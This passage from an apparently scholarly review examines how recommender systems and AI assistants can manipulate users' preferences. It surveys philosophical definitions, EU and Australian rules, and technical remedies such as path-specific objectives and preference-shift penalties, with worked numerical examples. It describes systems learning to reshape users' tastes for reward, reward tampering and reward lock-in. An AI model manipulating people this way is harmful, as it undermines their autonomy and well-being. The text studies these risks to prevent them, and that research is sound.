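Owen doesn't seem to fit either description. He hasn't been persuaded, because he doesn't think that another video is a good idea. Nor has he been coerced, at least as Susser and colleagues define it, since coercion leaves a person only one rational option. Owen can go to bed at any time, and that would be more rational. The app exploits the gap between what he thinks best and what he does, and this looks enough like manipulation to cast doubt on the claim that manipulation must be hidden.

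Susser and colleagues could answer that the banner reveals the app's aim but not its method. Owen may not know, for example, that the app has learned to save cooking disasters for half past eleven, when he is most likely to give in. If so, the app manipulates him on their account too. But then it is unclear how much a user has to know before an influence stops being covert. According to Carroll and colleagues, people may not know how a system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, and it isn't clear which of these matters.

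Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* offers another way to allow for open manipulation. It defines manipulation as careless influence, which is roughly influence exerted without care for whether it gives its target good reasons. This fits feeds trained on engagement very well. Such a feed will show Owen an excellent documentary or a cooking disaster, depending only on which he is more likely to watch. But it is equally careless when it picks the documentary, so the definition may class a feed's best recommendations as manipulative along with its worst.

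Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree with Benn and Lazar. They describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without that person's permission, and they claim that the user's own attitude determines whether a change was welcome or manipulative. Taken literally, their description excludes the partner who cleaned the house, because that partner's preferences stayed the same. However, they note that researchers often use "preference" loosely enough to include beliefs.

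### Where the verdicts part

| Account | Owen's feed | Marta's hotel | Ruth's jazz | Sam's novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if he understands it | Plausibly, if the wording exploits a bias | Yes | No |
| Bypassed reflection | Yes, unless trickery is necessary | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Faulty state of mind | Yes, if he has no reason to want more videos | No, if the claims are true | Only if she has a false belief about the service | No |
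| Undermined choice | Yes | Only if it leads her away from her own goals | Probably not, since she could easily skip the records | No |

The accounts agree only about Sam and disagree most sharply about Owen and Ruth. On the hidden-influence account, Ruth's service is manipulative and Owen's app is not, while Benn and Lazar's account implies roughly the opposite. Benn and Lazar might still object to Ruth's service, because they think it can be wrong to conceal a fact that would have weakened an influence, whether or not one calls that manipulation.

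This disagreement affects what a platform would have to do to stop manipulating people. If an influence is manipulative because it is hidden, a clear enough explanation solves the problem. But if it is manipulative because it undermines choice, a better banner won't help Owen, who needs an app that stops at midnight when he has asked it to.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, although people often assume that manipulation takes away some autonomy. Showing a loss of autonomy would therefore take separate evidence. Ruth might be an example, since she may have been deceived about a playlist but still runs her own life and can give good reasons for liking the records she likes.

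### Four elements for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that a definition of manipulation by an AI system might use, and consider how to measure each one. They don't choose between the accounts above.

- *Incentives*: the system has an influence incentive, whether to change people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological states.
- *Intent*: the system reliably acts on that incentive, in a way that looks like planning.
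- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the person ends up worse off.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't always lead to manipulation, because a system may never learn how to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance. But Carroll and colleagues expect that incentives will cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so engineers have good reason to look for these incentives.

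Covertness is difficult to measure because asking people doesn't work well. Both users and designers may be wrong about how a feed operates, and asking someone whether the feed has changed them in a particular way may itself prompt a "yes".

Whether an influence harms someone depends on what we compare her situation with. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition on which an action harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to Ruth, we would have to know what she would have listened to otherwise, and whether it would have been better for her than jazz. Carroll and colleagues also warn that any line between harmful and harmless changes in people's beliefs and preferences will be politically contentious.

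Manipulation shouldn't include all intentional influence, though some researchers have defined it that way to avoid that judgement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve a student's results. The software has an incentive to change the student's beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

A definition that required all four elements would be very narrow. It would exclude Owen's app, which isn't covert, and it would exclude Ruth's service if jazz has been good for her, because the service wouldn't have harmed her. It would also exclude Marta's site if the language model followed instructions and got no reward for changing her choice, even though the people who wrote those instructions meant to change it.

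### What an algorithm could intend

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, which is a reasonable requirement for people. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* notes that algorithms don't seem to have intentions and that their creators may not have manipulative ones, so it suggests leaving intention out of the definition.

A learning system tries things at random to see what works, and one of its random choices might happen to be covert and harmful. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too lax, since the system doesn't behave that way consistently. They therefore keep a notion of intent, but one that makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective.

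Researchers have tried to make this more exact. One definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, roughly counts an action as intended if the system performed it, could have done something else, and expected it to turn out at least as well as any alternative. This shows that Ruth's service meant to play jazz, but not whether it meant to change her taste. Hal Ashton's definition deals with results. A system intends a result of its action if:

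1. it could have acted differently;
2. it can observe whether the result occurs;
3. it foresees that the action will cause the result;
4. the result benefits it.

Suppose the service adds one record a day to Ruth's playlist for 180 days. It earns 1 point for each pop record she plays through, and she plays 90% of them through. It earns 1.5 points for each jazz record she plays through, because the royalties are lower, but in January she plays only 40% of them through. After thirty jazz records she has acquired the taste, and from then on she plays 90% of jazz records through.

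| Strategy | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always pop | 180 × 0.9 × 1 | 162 |
| Always jazz, and her taste changes | 30 × 0.4 × 1.5 + 150 × 0.9 × 1.5 | 220.5 |
| Always jazz, if her taste could not change | 180 × 0.4 × 1.5 | 108 |

A system that plans over the whole period will choose jazz because her taste will change. It meets all four of Ashton's conditions if it has a model that predicts the change and data that show it happening, such as how often she skips a record.

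A system with no such explicit model is harder to judge. Carroll and colleagues suggest borrowing a definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. This gives much the same test as the earlier one for exploiting a shift. If the service switches from jazz to pop when retrained in a simulation where nothing alters Ruth's taste, it was playing jazz to change her taste.

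Now suppose jazz is so cheap that each record earns 2.5 points. Even in January, a jazz record is worth 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point on average, and a pop record is worth 0.9. A myopic system will play jazz without taking into account what happens to her taste, and will still play it in the simulation where her taste is fixed. It doesn't intend to change her, but she hears the same records as before and ends up with the same taste. If manipulation requires intent, one service manipulated Ruth and the other didn't, although she couldn't tell them apart.

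This may be a reason to look at the company instead. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that human manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. Executives who tell engineers to raise retention and never check how the system does it might well meet that standard. Carroll and colleagues also insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

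### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Lawmakers have had to settle some of these questions in order to write enforceable rules. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a practice only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone places on the market, puts into service or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
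2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The Act doesn't define "manipulative", but its preamble covers both techniques that people aren't consciously aware of and techniques that they are aware of but can't control or resist. This is closer to Benn and Lazar's position on hiddenness than to that of Susser and colleagues. Owen's banner would therefore not automatically protect his app.

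The EU AI Act is less clear about whether manipulation requires intent. "Purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate, while "or the effect" suggests that results are enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the final text, proposed interpreting "purposefully" in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. Intent in this sense would exclude accidents but include a system that systematically manipulates people to bring about some outcome. The paper considered covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warned against relying on it too much, because the proxy sometimes backfires.

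The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Under these guidelines, the ban applies only if all its conditions are met and there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. A system can fall under the ban even if it learned manipulative techniques in training without any human intending it to, which is close to Carroll and colleagues' proposal on intent. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

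The requirement of significant harm excludes most ordinary cases. Nobody is worse off because Marta stayed in a sustainable hotel or because Ruth loves jazz, so neither practice would be illegal under this article, whatever methods the systems used. Owen might have a case if he could show that lack of sleep had seriously damaged his health. He would also have to show that the app impaired his ability to make an *informed* decision, which would be difficult because he had read the banner.

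### Deceptive design and recommenders in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader rule on manipulation, which doesn't require harm. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists examples of practices that guidelines might cover, including making one choice more prominent than another, asking again after a user has chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it.

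The rule doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's laws on unfair commercial practices or data protection, and its examples concern buttons and menus more than the order of videos. It is still relevant to Owen's case because autoplay is part of how his app's interface operates.

Recommenders have rules of their own. Under Article 27, a platform's terms must explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender systems, including why some criteria matter more than others, and any options users have to change them. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. If these rules applied to Ruth's music service, it would have to disclose that royalties were a main reason for its choices. (They may not apply, because the Act's definition of a platform covers services that distribute material supplied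 by their users, and her service may only stream records that it licenses.)

Articles 34 and 35 deal with harm, and a platform can breach them without deceiving anyone. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including serious negative effects on users' physical and mental well-being, and consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to those risks. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks.

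### TikTok's rabbit holes

The European Commission has now used Articles 34 and 35 against a recommender. On 6 November 2026, it announced a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission says this can be harmful when the endless repetition involves content about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The finding concerns both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it.

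Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). An earlier preliminary finding had covered infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as the recommender (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). TikTok disputes the November finding. If the Commission confirms it, the company could have to pay up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

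Part of the Commission's reasoning is the familiar point that watching something doesn't show a person wants more of it. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the full press release on users who repeatedly watch or like potentially triggering videos, such as those about weight loss. The system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more of them.

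*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In that report, TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly seeing similar videos might damage people's well-being even when each video complies with the rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", so a reader can't tell how it rated repetition by itself. It rated the category's risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

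TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos. The report didn't say how much repetition they allow. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the models deal with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets five sad videos in a row.

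The Commission's case doesn't require any change in what users like. Suppose a teenager has always been drawn to videos about weight loss, and her feed goes from showing her two a day to fifty while her interest stays the same. The finding is about this kind of exposure. It would not apply to Ruth, whose tastes changed a great deal without harming her.

### Australia's opt-out

Australia's "my feed, my way" proposal would require social media companies to let people opt out of the algorithm and return to a feed of friends, family and pages they follow, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), a news-agency report from September. The same legislation would make companies responsible for protecting under-18s from pornography, online bullying and content that encourages eating disorders, and fine those that fail.

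The opt-out doesn't require anyone to prove manipulation or harm, but people may not use it. The report cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. The rest might be satisfied with their feeds, or they might be like Owen, who could delete his app tonight but won't. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, adds that those who do opt out will find their new feed quieter.

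Switching off the algorithm also doesn't reverse its earlier effects, as the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests. An Australian who opts out after three years would get a feed of pages she follows, some of which the algorithm introduced to her.

A switch that turned off autoplay but kept the recommendations might suit Owen better, and he could set it in the morning. Isola expects that the EU's forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give consumers effective ways to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

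### Process, harm or preference

| Rule | What it targets |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A process, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A process: deception, manipulation or impaired choice |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | A process: whether users get an explanation and an alternative |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Harm, through a duty to assess and reduce risks |
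| Australia's planned opt-out | A process: whether users can refuse the algorithm |
| Australia's planned duties towards under-18s | Harm |

None of these rules makes it an offence to change someone's preferences. That seems sensible, since a general ban would also cover the maths software and any service that helps people discover music. But it means a platform could change what millions of people enjoy, for its own profit, and still comply with every rule in the table, as long as it explained itself, offered an alternative and did no serious harm.

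A law that did target changes in preference would need a way to prove them. The AI Act already has a smaller version of this problem, because its fourth condition concerns decisions that people would not otherwise have taken. For a single purchase, a court could look at what similar customers did who didn't encounter the technique. For Ruth's six months of listening, the court would have to work out what music she would have come to love without the service, or with a service that chose her records differently.

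## Judging preference shifts against what would have happened otherwise

A court hearing Ruth's case would need a *baseline*, a course of preferences against which to measure the service's effect. Several groups of computer scientists have proposed using such a comparison to train or test recommender systems. With a baseline, engineers don't have to ask users whether they welcome a change, or decide which tastes are good and bad. They do have to decide what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult.

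### Holding people to where they started

The simplest baseline is what the user liked on the day she joined. If Nadia joined in January, engineers could model her preferences then and use that fixed model to score every later recommendation. A cooking video that scored 0.9 in January would still score 0.9 in June, so making her like cooking less would not directly raise the system's score.

People's interests change for many reasons. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a study of personalised AI, tracked 1,554 sustained interests in the records of real users. It classed 77% of them as reinforced, because the user kept returning to the same category, and 13% as fading. *MEMOIR* (2026) compared the kinds of products that Amazon customers reviewed in successive periods and found an average difference of 0.795, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap).

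Both figures describe behaviour, and the second probably exaggerates how much tastes change. A customer who reviews only a phone case in spring and a pair of shoes in summer would score 1, although she may just have needed both. Still, a frozen baseline would treat every real change as a departure, including changes that the recommender did not influence.

A system can also stop people from changing. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If its developers then train it to satisfy those wants over many conversations, it may encourage the patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the model every few months may not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie from changing, he will ask for the same things again. Carroll and colleagues call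 this *reward lock-in*.

### The preferences she would have had

A less rigid baseline lets preferences change, but only as they would have changed without the system's influence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues developed this idea for AI systems in general in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They worried that a system whose users can revise its goals might influence those revisions to get an easier goal.

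The proposed solution starts with a fixed "safe" policy, a simple way of behaving that influences the user as little as possible. The system predicts what goals the user would have given it if it had followed the safe policy, and pursues those goals in the real world.

For Nadia's service, the safe policy might be a list of videos picked by human editors. Suppose six months of this list would have moved her preferences from 0.9 for cooking and 0.2 for crime to 0.7 and 0.5, but the real feed moved them to 0.3 and 0.8. The system would score a crime video at 0.5, the value it would have had for her after six months of the editors' list, although she now values it at 0.8. Nothing the system shows her can raise that 0.5, so it has no incentive to change her taste for crime videos.

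The system still has a reason to learn more about the user, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it could do so in objectionable ways, such as forcibly interrogating her. Its prediction of what she would otherwise have preferred is also reliable only if it can learn what shapes her preferences, and if those influences work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds.

More awkwardly, the system may ignore something the user really wants. Suppose a documentary gives Nadia nightmares and she asks the service to stop showing her murders. On the editors' list, she would never have seen the documentary and so would never have made the request. The system may therefore disregard it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in general terms.

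### Cutting the path through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, and a user's preferences are an obvious candidate.

Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram allows an incentive to control a user's preferences only if some path of arrows runs from the system's action, through her preferences, to its reward. So the training calculation cuts the arrows that lead from the system's actions to her preferences:

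1. Choose a default way of behaving.
2. Estimate how her preferences would develop under that default.
3. Score each possible action as if her preferences had developed that way, while letting everything else respond to the action as usual.

Engineers can estimate how users' preferences would otherwise have changed by simulating a trusted recommender, using a rule for how preferences usually change, or assuming that preferences stay fixed. Experiments alone generally can't reveal how preferences would have changed over more than one step, so the estimate also depends on assumptions about cause and effect.

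In a simple example, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot could push them into the river. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person and takes the short way. A robot trained on the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way and doesn't stop to help, because helping earns no points. A recommender trained like this could similarly recommend crime documentaries to Nadia after she picked up a taste for them from a friend, but it would have no incentive to create that taste.

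Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the system build loyalty through good service. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

The drift continued, however, because some of it was a side effect of the recommendations. As in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations changed people somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster.

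The method makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also note that the content that most interests someone, given her current views, might also be what would radicalise her. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable.

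### Predicting what a new recommender would do to people

If side effects matter, engineers have to consider how users' preferences change as well as what the system has an incentive to do. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to predict those changes before a platform launches a new recommender, using records of what past users saw and chose.

Preferences don't appear in those records, so the method begins with an assumption about how people choose:

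probability of choosing *x* ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × e^(β *u* · *x*)

As before, *u* · *x* is the item's value to the user, and β measures how consistently she picks what she values most. If Nadia's slate in January is half cooking and half crime, she picks cooking 67% of the time when β is 1 and 94% of the time when β is 4. Without some assumption of this kind, the task seems hopeless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect.

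A neural network then estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and the formula uses that estimate to predict her next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people actually made, without using any direct data on their preferences.

To test a new recommender, the engineers let it pick a slate for a simulated user. They then draw her choice from the predicted probabilities, add the slate and the choice to her history, and repeat. Averaging many such runs shows how her preferences would probably change.

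Existing users' preferences may already have changed under the old recommender, so a second network uses a user's later choices to estimate what she liked at the start. A third predicts how her preferences would have developed from there under a different recommender.

### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

The predictions don't show whether a shift is a bad one. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They list a few *safe shifts* that they more or less trust, and treat large departures from them as a warning. They measure a departure by adding up, over all the items the user picks,

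*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where *u*ₜ is her preferences under the recommender, *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what they would have been under the safe shift, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. For Nadia in June, with her January preferences as the safe ones, each video contributes as follows:

| Video she picks | Value to her in June | Value by her January preferences | Contribution to *D* |
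|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Cooking | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Poisoned wedding cake | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

*D* measures how much more Nadia values the things she watches than her "safe" self would have. It can be negative, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If she watched equal numbers of crime and cooking videos, her total would be zero, even though her tastes have changed a great deal. Carroll and colleagues say that other formulas could easily replace *D*.

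Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no shift at all, which they describe as very crude. The other is the *natural shift*, which would ideally be how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and take in everything on offer instead of a small, biased selection. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers substitute one who receives random recommendations, which at least aren't chosen to serve any aim.

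Subtracting both distances from the training objective amounts to scoring each item by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations, then adding the three scores. Suppose random recommendations would have moved Nadia's preferences to (0.7, 0.5), just as the editors' list would. With equal weights, a crime video then scores 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and a cooking video scores 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.9. On current preferences alone, the crime video would have scored higher, 0.8 to 0.3.

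### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because the true preferences of real users are unknown. They represented each user's preferences as an angle on a circle, and most users started near 130°. At each step, users tended to drift towards preferences that suited what they expected the feed to show them.

The researchers made users more consistent around 80° and 270° on the circle, with β reaching 1 at the first and 4 at the second. Consistent users are easier to please, so a recommender could score higher by moving people to 270°. With random recommendations, users tended to drift towards 80° instead. The long-horizon system drove them strongly to 270°, and the myopic system did so to a lesser degree.

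The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated runs. Each row uses a different set of preferences to score the items users picked, and the first row is the ordinary measure of engagement.

| Scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
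| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system scored higher than the other system on engagement (7.49 against 5.71) but lower when judged by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). Users with their initial preferences would have got roughly nothing from what they later watched. Adding the penalty to long-horizon training raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28.

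The rise in the combined score is less impressive than it looks, because the penalty trained the system to maximise exactly that score. The fall in engagement is more informative. Engagement fell by about 30%, to below what the plain myopic system achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this fall slight, but few platforms would accept it voluntarily.

Those figures also come from training and testing with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When the researchers used only what their networks had learned from the records, the penalised system still scored much higher. But the estimates overrated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. A platform relying on such estimates would have ranked the two systems correctly but badly underestimated the problem with the unpenalised one.

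The test conditions also favoured the method. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which a recommender could do better by influencing users, and they say that real settings may not be like that. About half of the training records came from a nearly random recommender, which made the effects of a random one easier to predict. Real users would also change for reasons the simulation left out, such as new beliefs about the world. So the experiment shows that the method can work if people behave roughly as it assumes, but nobody has yet established that they do.

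### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

A system could make someone miserable even with a perfect estimate of his natural preferences. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues illustrated this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start, and he would hate living as a poet.

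Suppose the ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each month spent as a poet, while Derek the poet gives it −10, and both give 0 to a month without poetry. (Only the −10 comes from the original example.) The assistant plans for a year:

| Whose preferences count | Encourage him all year | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Derek at the start | 12 × 10 = 120 | 0 |
| Derek as he would have been without the assistant | 12 × 10 = 120 | 0 |
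| Derek at each moment | 10 + 11 × (−10) = −100 | 0 |

Left to himself, Derek would never write a line of poetry and would go on dreaming of it, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. An assistant that follows either will push him into poetry and keep him there, whatever he says about it. This will change his preferences, although both baselines were meant to remove the incentive to do that. The change is an unavoidable side effect of giving Derek what he initially wants, because becoming a poet makes him stop wanting to be one.

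The best plan is stranger if we judge by his preferences at the end of the year. It keeps him writing for eleven months and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns, and he looks back on eleven months of poetry with satisfaction, which gives a score of 110.

Carroll and colleagues regard pushing Derek into poetry as a mistake, though they acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts. It isn't obvious that they are right, since Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and many people admire writers who made that choice. It seems harder to defend an assistant that would carry on for years without giving any weight to his misery.

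### Eight objectives and how each can fail

Derek's case is one of several that Carroll and colleagues used to compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. Some objectives refer to an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | It rewards turning users into people who give higher scores, as with Bob and the conspiracy videos |
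| Final reward | The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | It can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had under inaction | It gives up on helping people to change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
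| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided their preferences develop exactly as they would under inaction | It may leave the system with little or nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | It permits clickbait, gives up useful planning, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still move the user away from it |
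| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | It may permit only inaction |

The proposals described so far fall mostly in the middle of this table. Carroll and colleagues place Farquhar's method and their own 2022 method under natural shifts, although the 2022 method also gives weight to current and initial preferences. Combining these hedges against choosing the wrong objective, but the results depend on the weights. With enough weight on Derek's current misery, for example, the assistant would leave him alone.

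### Why a unanimous vote may permit nothing

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy has this property if every set of preferences the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction), for every θ

EUθ(π) is the total score that the user in cognitive state θ would expect to give policy π. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD then picks a *Pareto efficient* one, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the others.

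ParetoUD can permit influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but whether stuck, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would rank staying stuck as the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to push Taylor towards either career, but doesn't determine which one.

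Each conspiracy video would leave the original Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so he vetoes it. Because Diana's scores have the same structure, ParetoUD forbids a personal trainer from nudging her off the couch to exercise, just as it forbids a recommender from radicalising Bob.

Unanimity gets harder to reach as the number of possible selves grows. Suppose a music service could play someone her first opera. Almost every person she might become would be glad to have heard it. But if some sequence of recommendations could turn her into a heavy-metal purist who despises opera, that possible self also has a veto, however unlikely she is to exist. A feed that can change a person in thousands of ways would give a veto to thousands of possible selves.

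Carroll and colleagues accept that the criterion is often too restrictive. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, the developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a persuasive chatbot, but its meaning is less clear for a recommender, because a feed that does nothing would show a blank screen. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

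### Is a random feed natural?

Most of these methods need some account of what would have happened otherwise. Random recommendations are a convenient baseline because engineers can simulate them or even show them to real users. But nobody's tastes develop from random recommendations in ordinary life. Without her video service, Nadia would have watched television, borrowed her sister's books or joined another service.

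A random feed also affects users. It changed the simulated readers in Farquhar's experiment, and in Carroll's it moved users towards 80°. On a real service, its effects would depend on what the catalogue contains. If a service has forty videos about bread and four thousand crime documentaries, a random choice between them will be a crime documentary 99% of the time. The "natural" Nadia who gets this feed might end up more interested in crime documentaries than the real one.

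The choice of baseline can even reverse the verdict. Suppose a rival service would have taken Nadia's taste for crime to 0.9. For each crime video she watches in June, the comparison then comes out like this:

| Baseline | Value of a crime video by that baseline | Her June value minus the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Her January preferences | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Random recommendations | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The rival service | 0.9 | −0.1 |

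The most realistic baseline is probably how users' preferences would have changed on a rival platform. But if every large platform trained on engagement and moved its users in the same direction, this comparison would make each one look harmless, because its users would have changed about as much elsewhere. A baseline without any recommenders would avoid this problem, but nobody has good data on how people's tastes would develop without them.

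### When the natural course is a bad one

Even an exact account of how each user would have developed without the service wouldn't show whether that development was good. Without any recommender, a lonely teenager might become obsessed with dieting, and a retired man might grow steadily more suspicious of his neighbours. A system that stays close to the natural shift would do nothing to prevent either. It would also count a welcome change, such as Ruth's love of jazz, as a departure from that shift.

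Defenders of baselines can reply that Carroll and colleagues never claimed in 2022 that every departure from the baseline is bad. Their list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, and they treat a large departure as a reason to investigate. They also point out that ordinary engagement training already implies a judgment about preference shifts, since it gives them a penalty of zero, and on that view a rough penalty only has to be better than none.

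Farquhar and colleagues have a different defence. They aim to stop the system from using preferences as a means to its own reward, rather than to keep preferences fixed or steer them along a natural course. They see this as an advantage over having somebody specify which preferences are desirable. Carroll and colleagues replied in 2024 that the inaction policy is useful for analysing a system even when it is hard to define in practice, and that this difficulty is a reason for extra caution about influence.

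These replies work well for a warning system. If a platform's analysts learned that a new recommender would move a million people far from where random recommendations would take them, they would have good reason to investigate before launch, and could decide the shift was fine. The replies work less well when the penalty is part of the training objective, because nobody then reviews the individual cases. The system would avoid leading Ruth to jazz for the same reason it would avoid leading Bob to conspiracy theories.

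Carroll and colleagues mention a possible extension that could separate the two. Their framework uses a user's preferences to score what the system does, but it can't use them to directly score a change in those preferences. If it could, Ruth might give a high score to becoming someone who loves jazz, and Bob a very low one to becoming a conspiracy theorist, even if both shifts were equally far from the baseline.

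## Preferences about one's own preferences

Ruth and Bob would express meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, by giving such scores. Philosophers and economists discussed meta-preferences long before anyone applied them to recommender systems. There are several kinds, and they are easy to confuse.

### Wanting to want something

Much of the vocabulary for preferences about preferences comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson 1982). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something, such as wanting to watch another video. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a certain desire, such as wanting not to want to watch another video.

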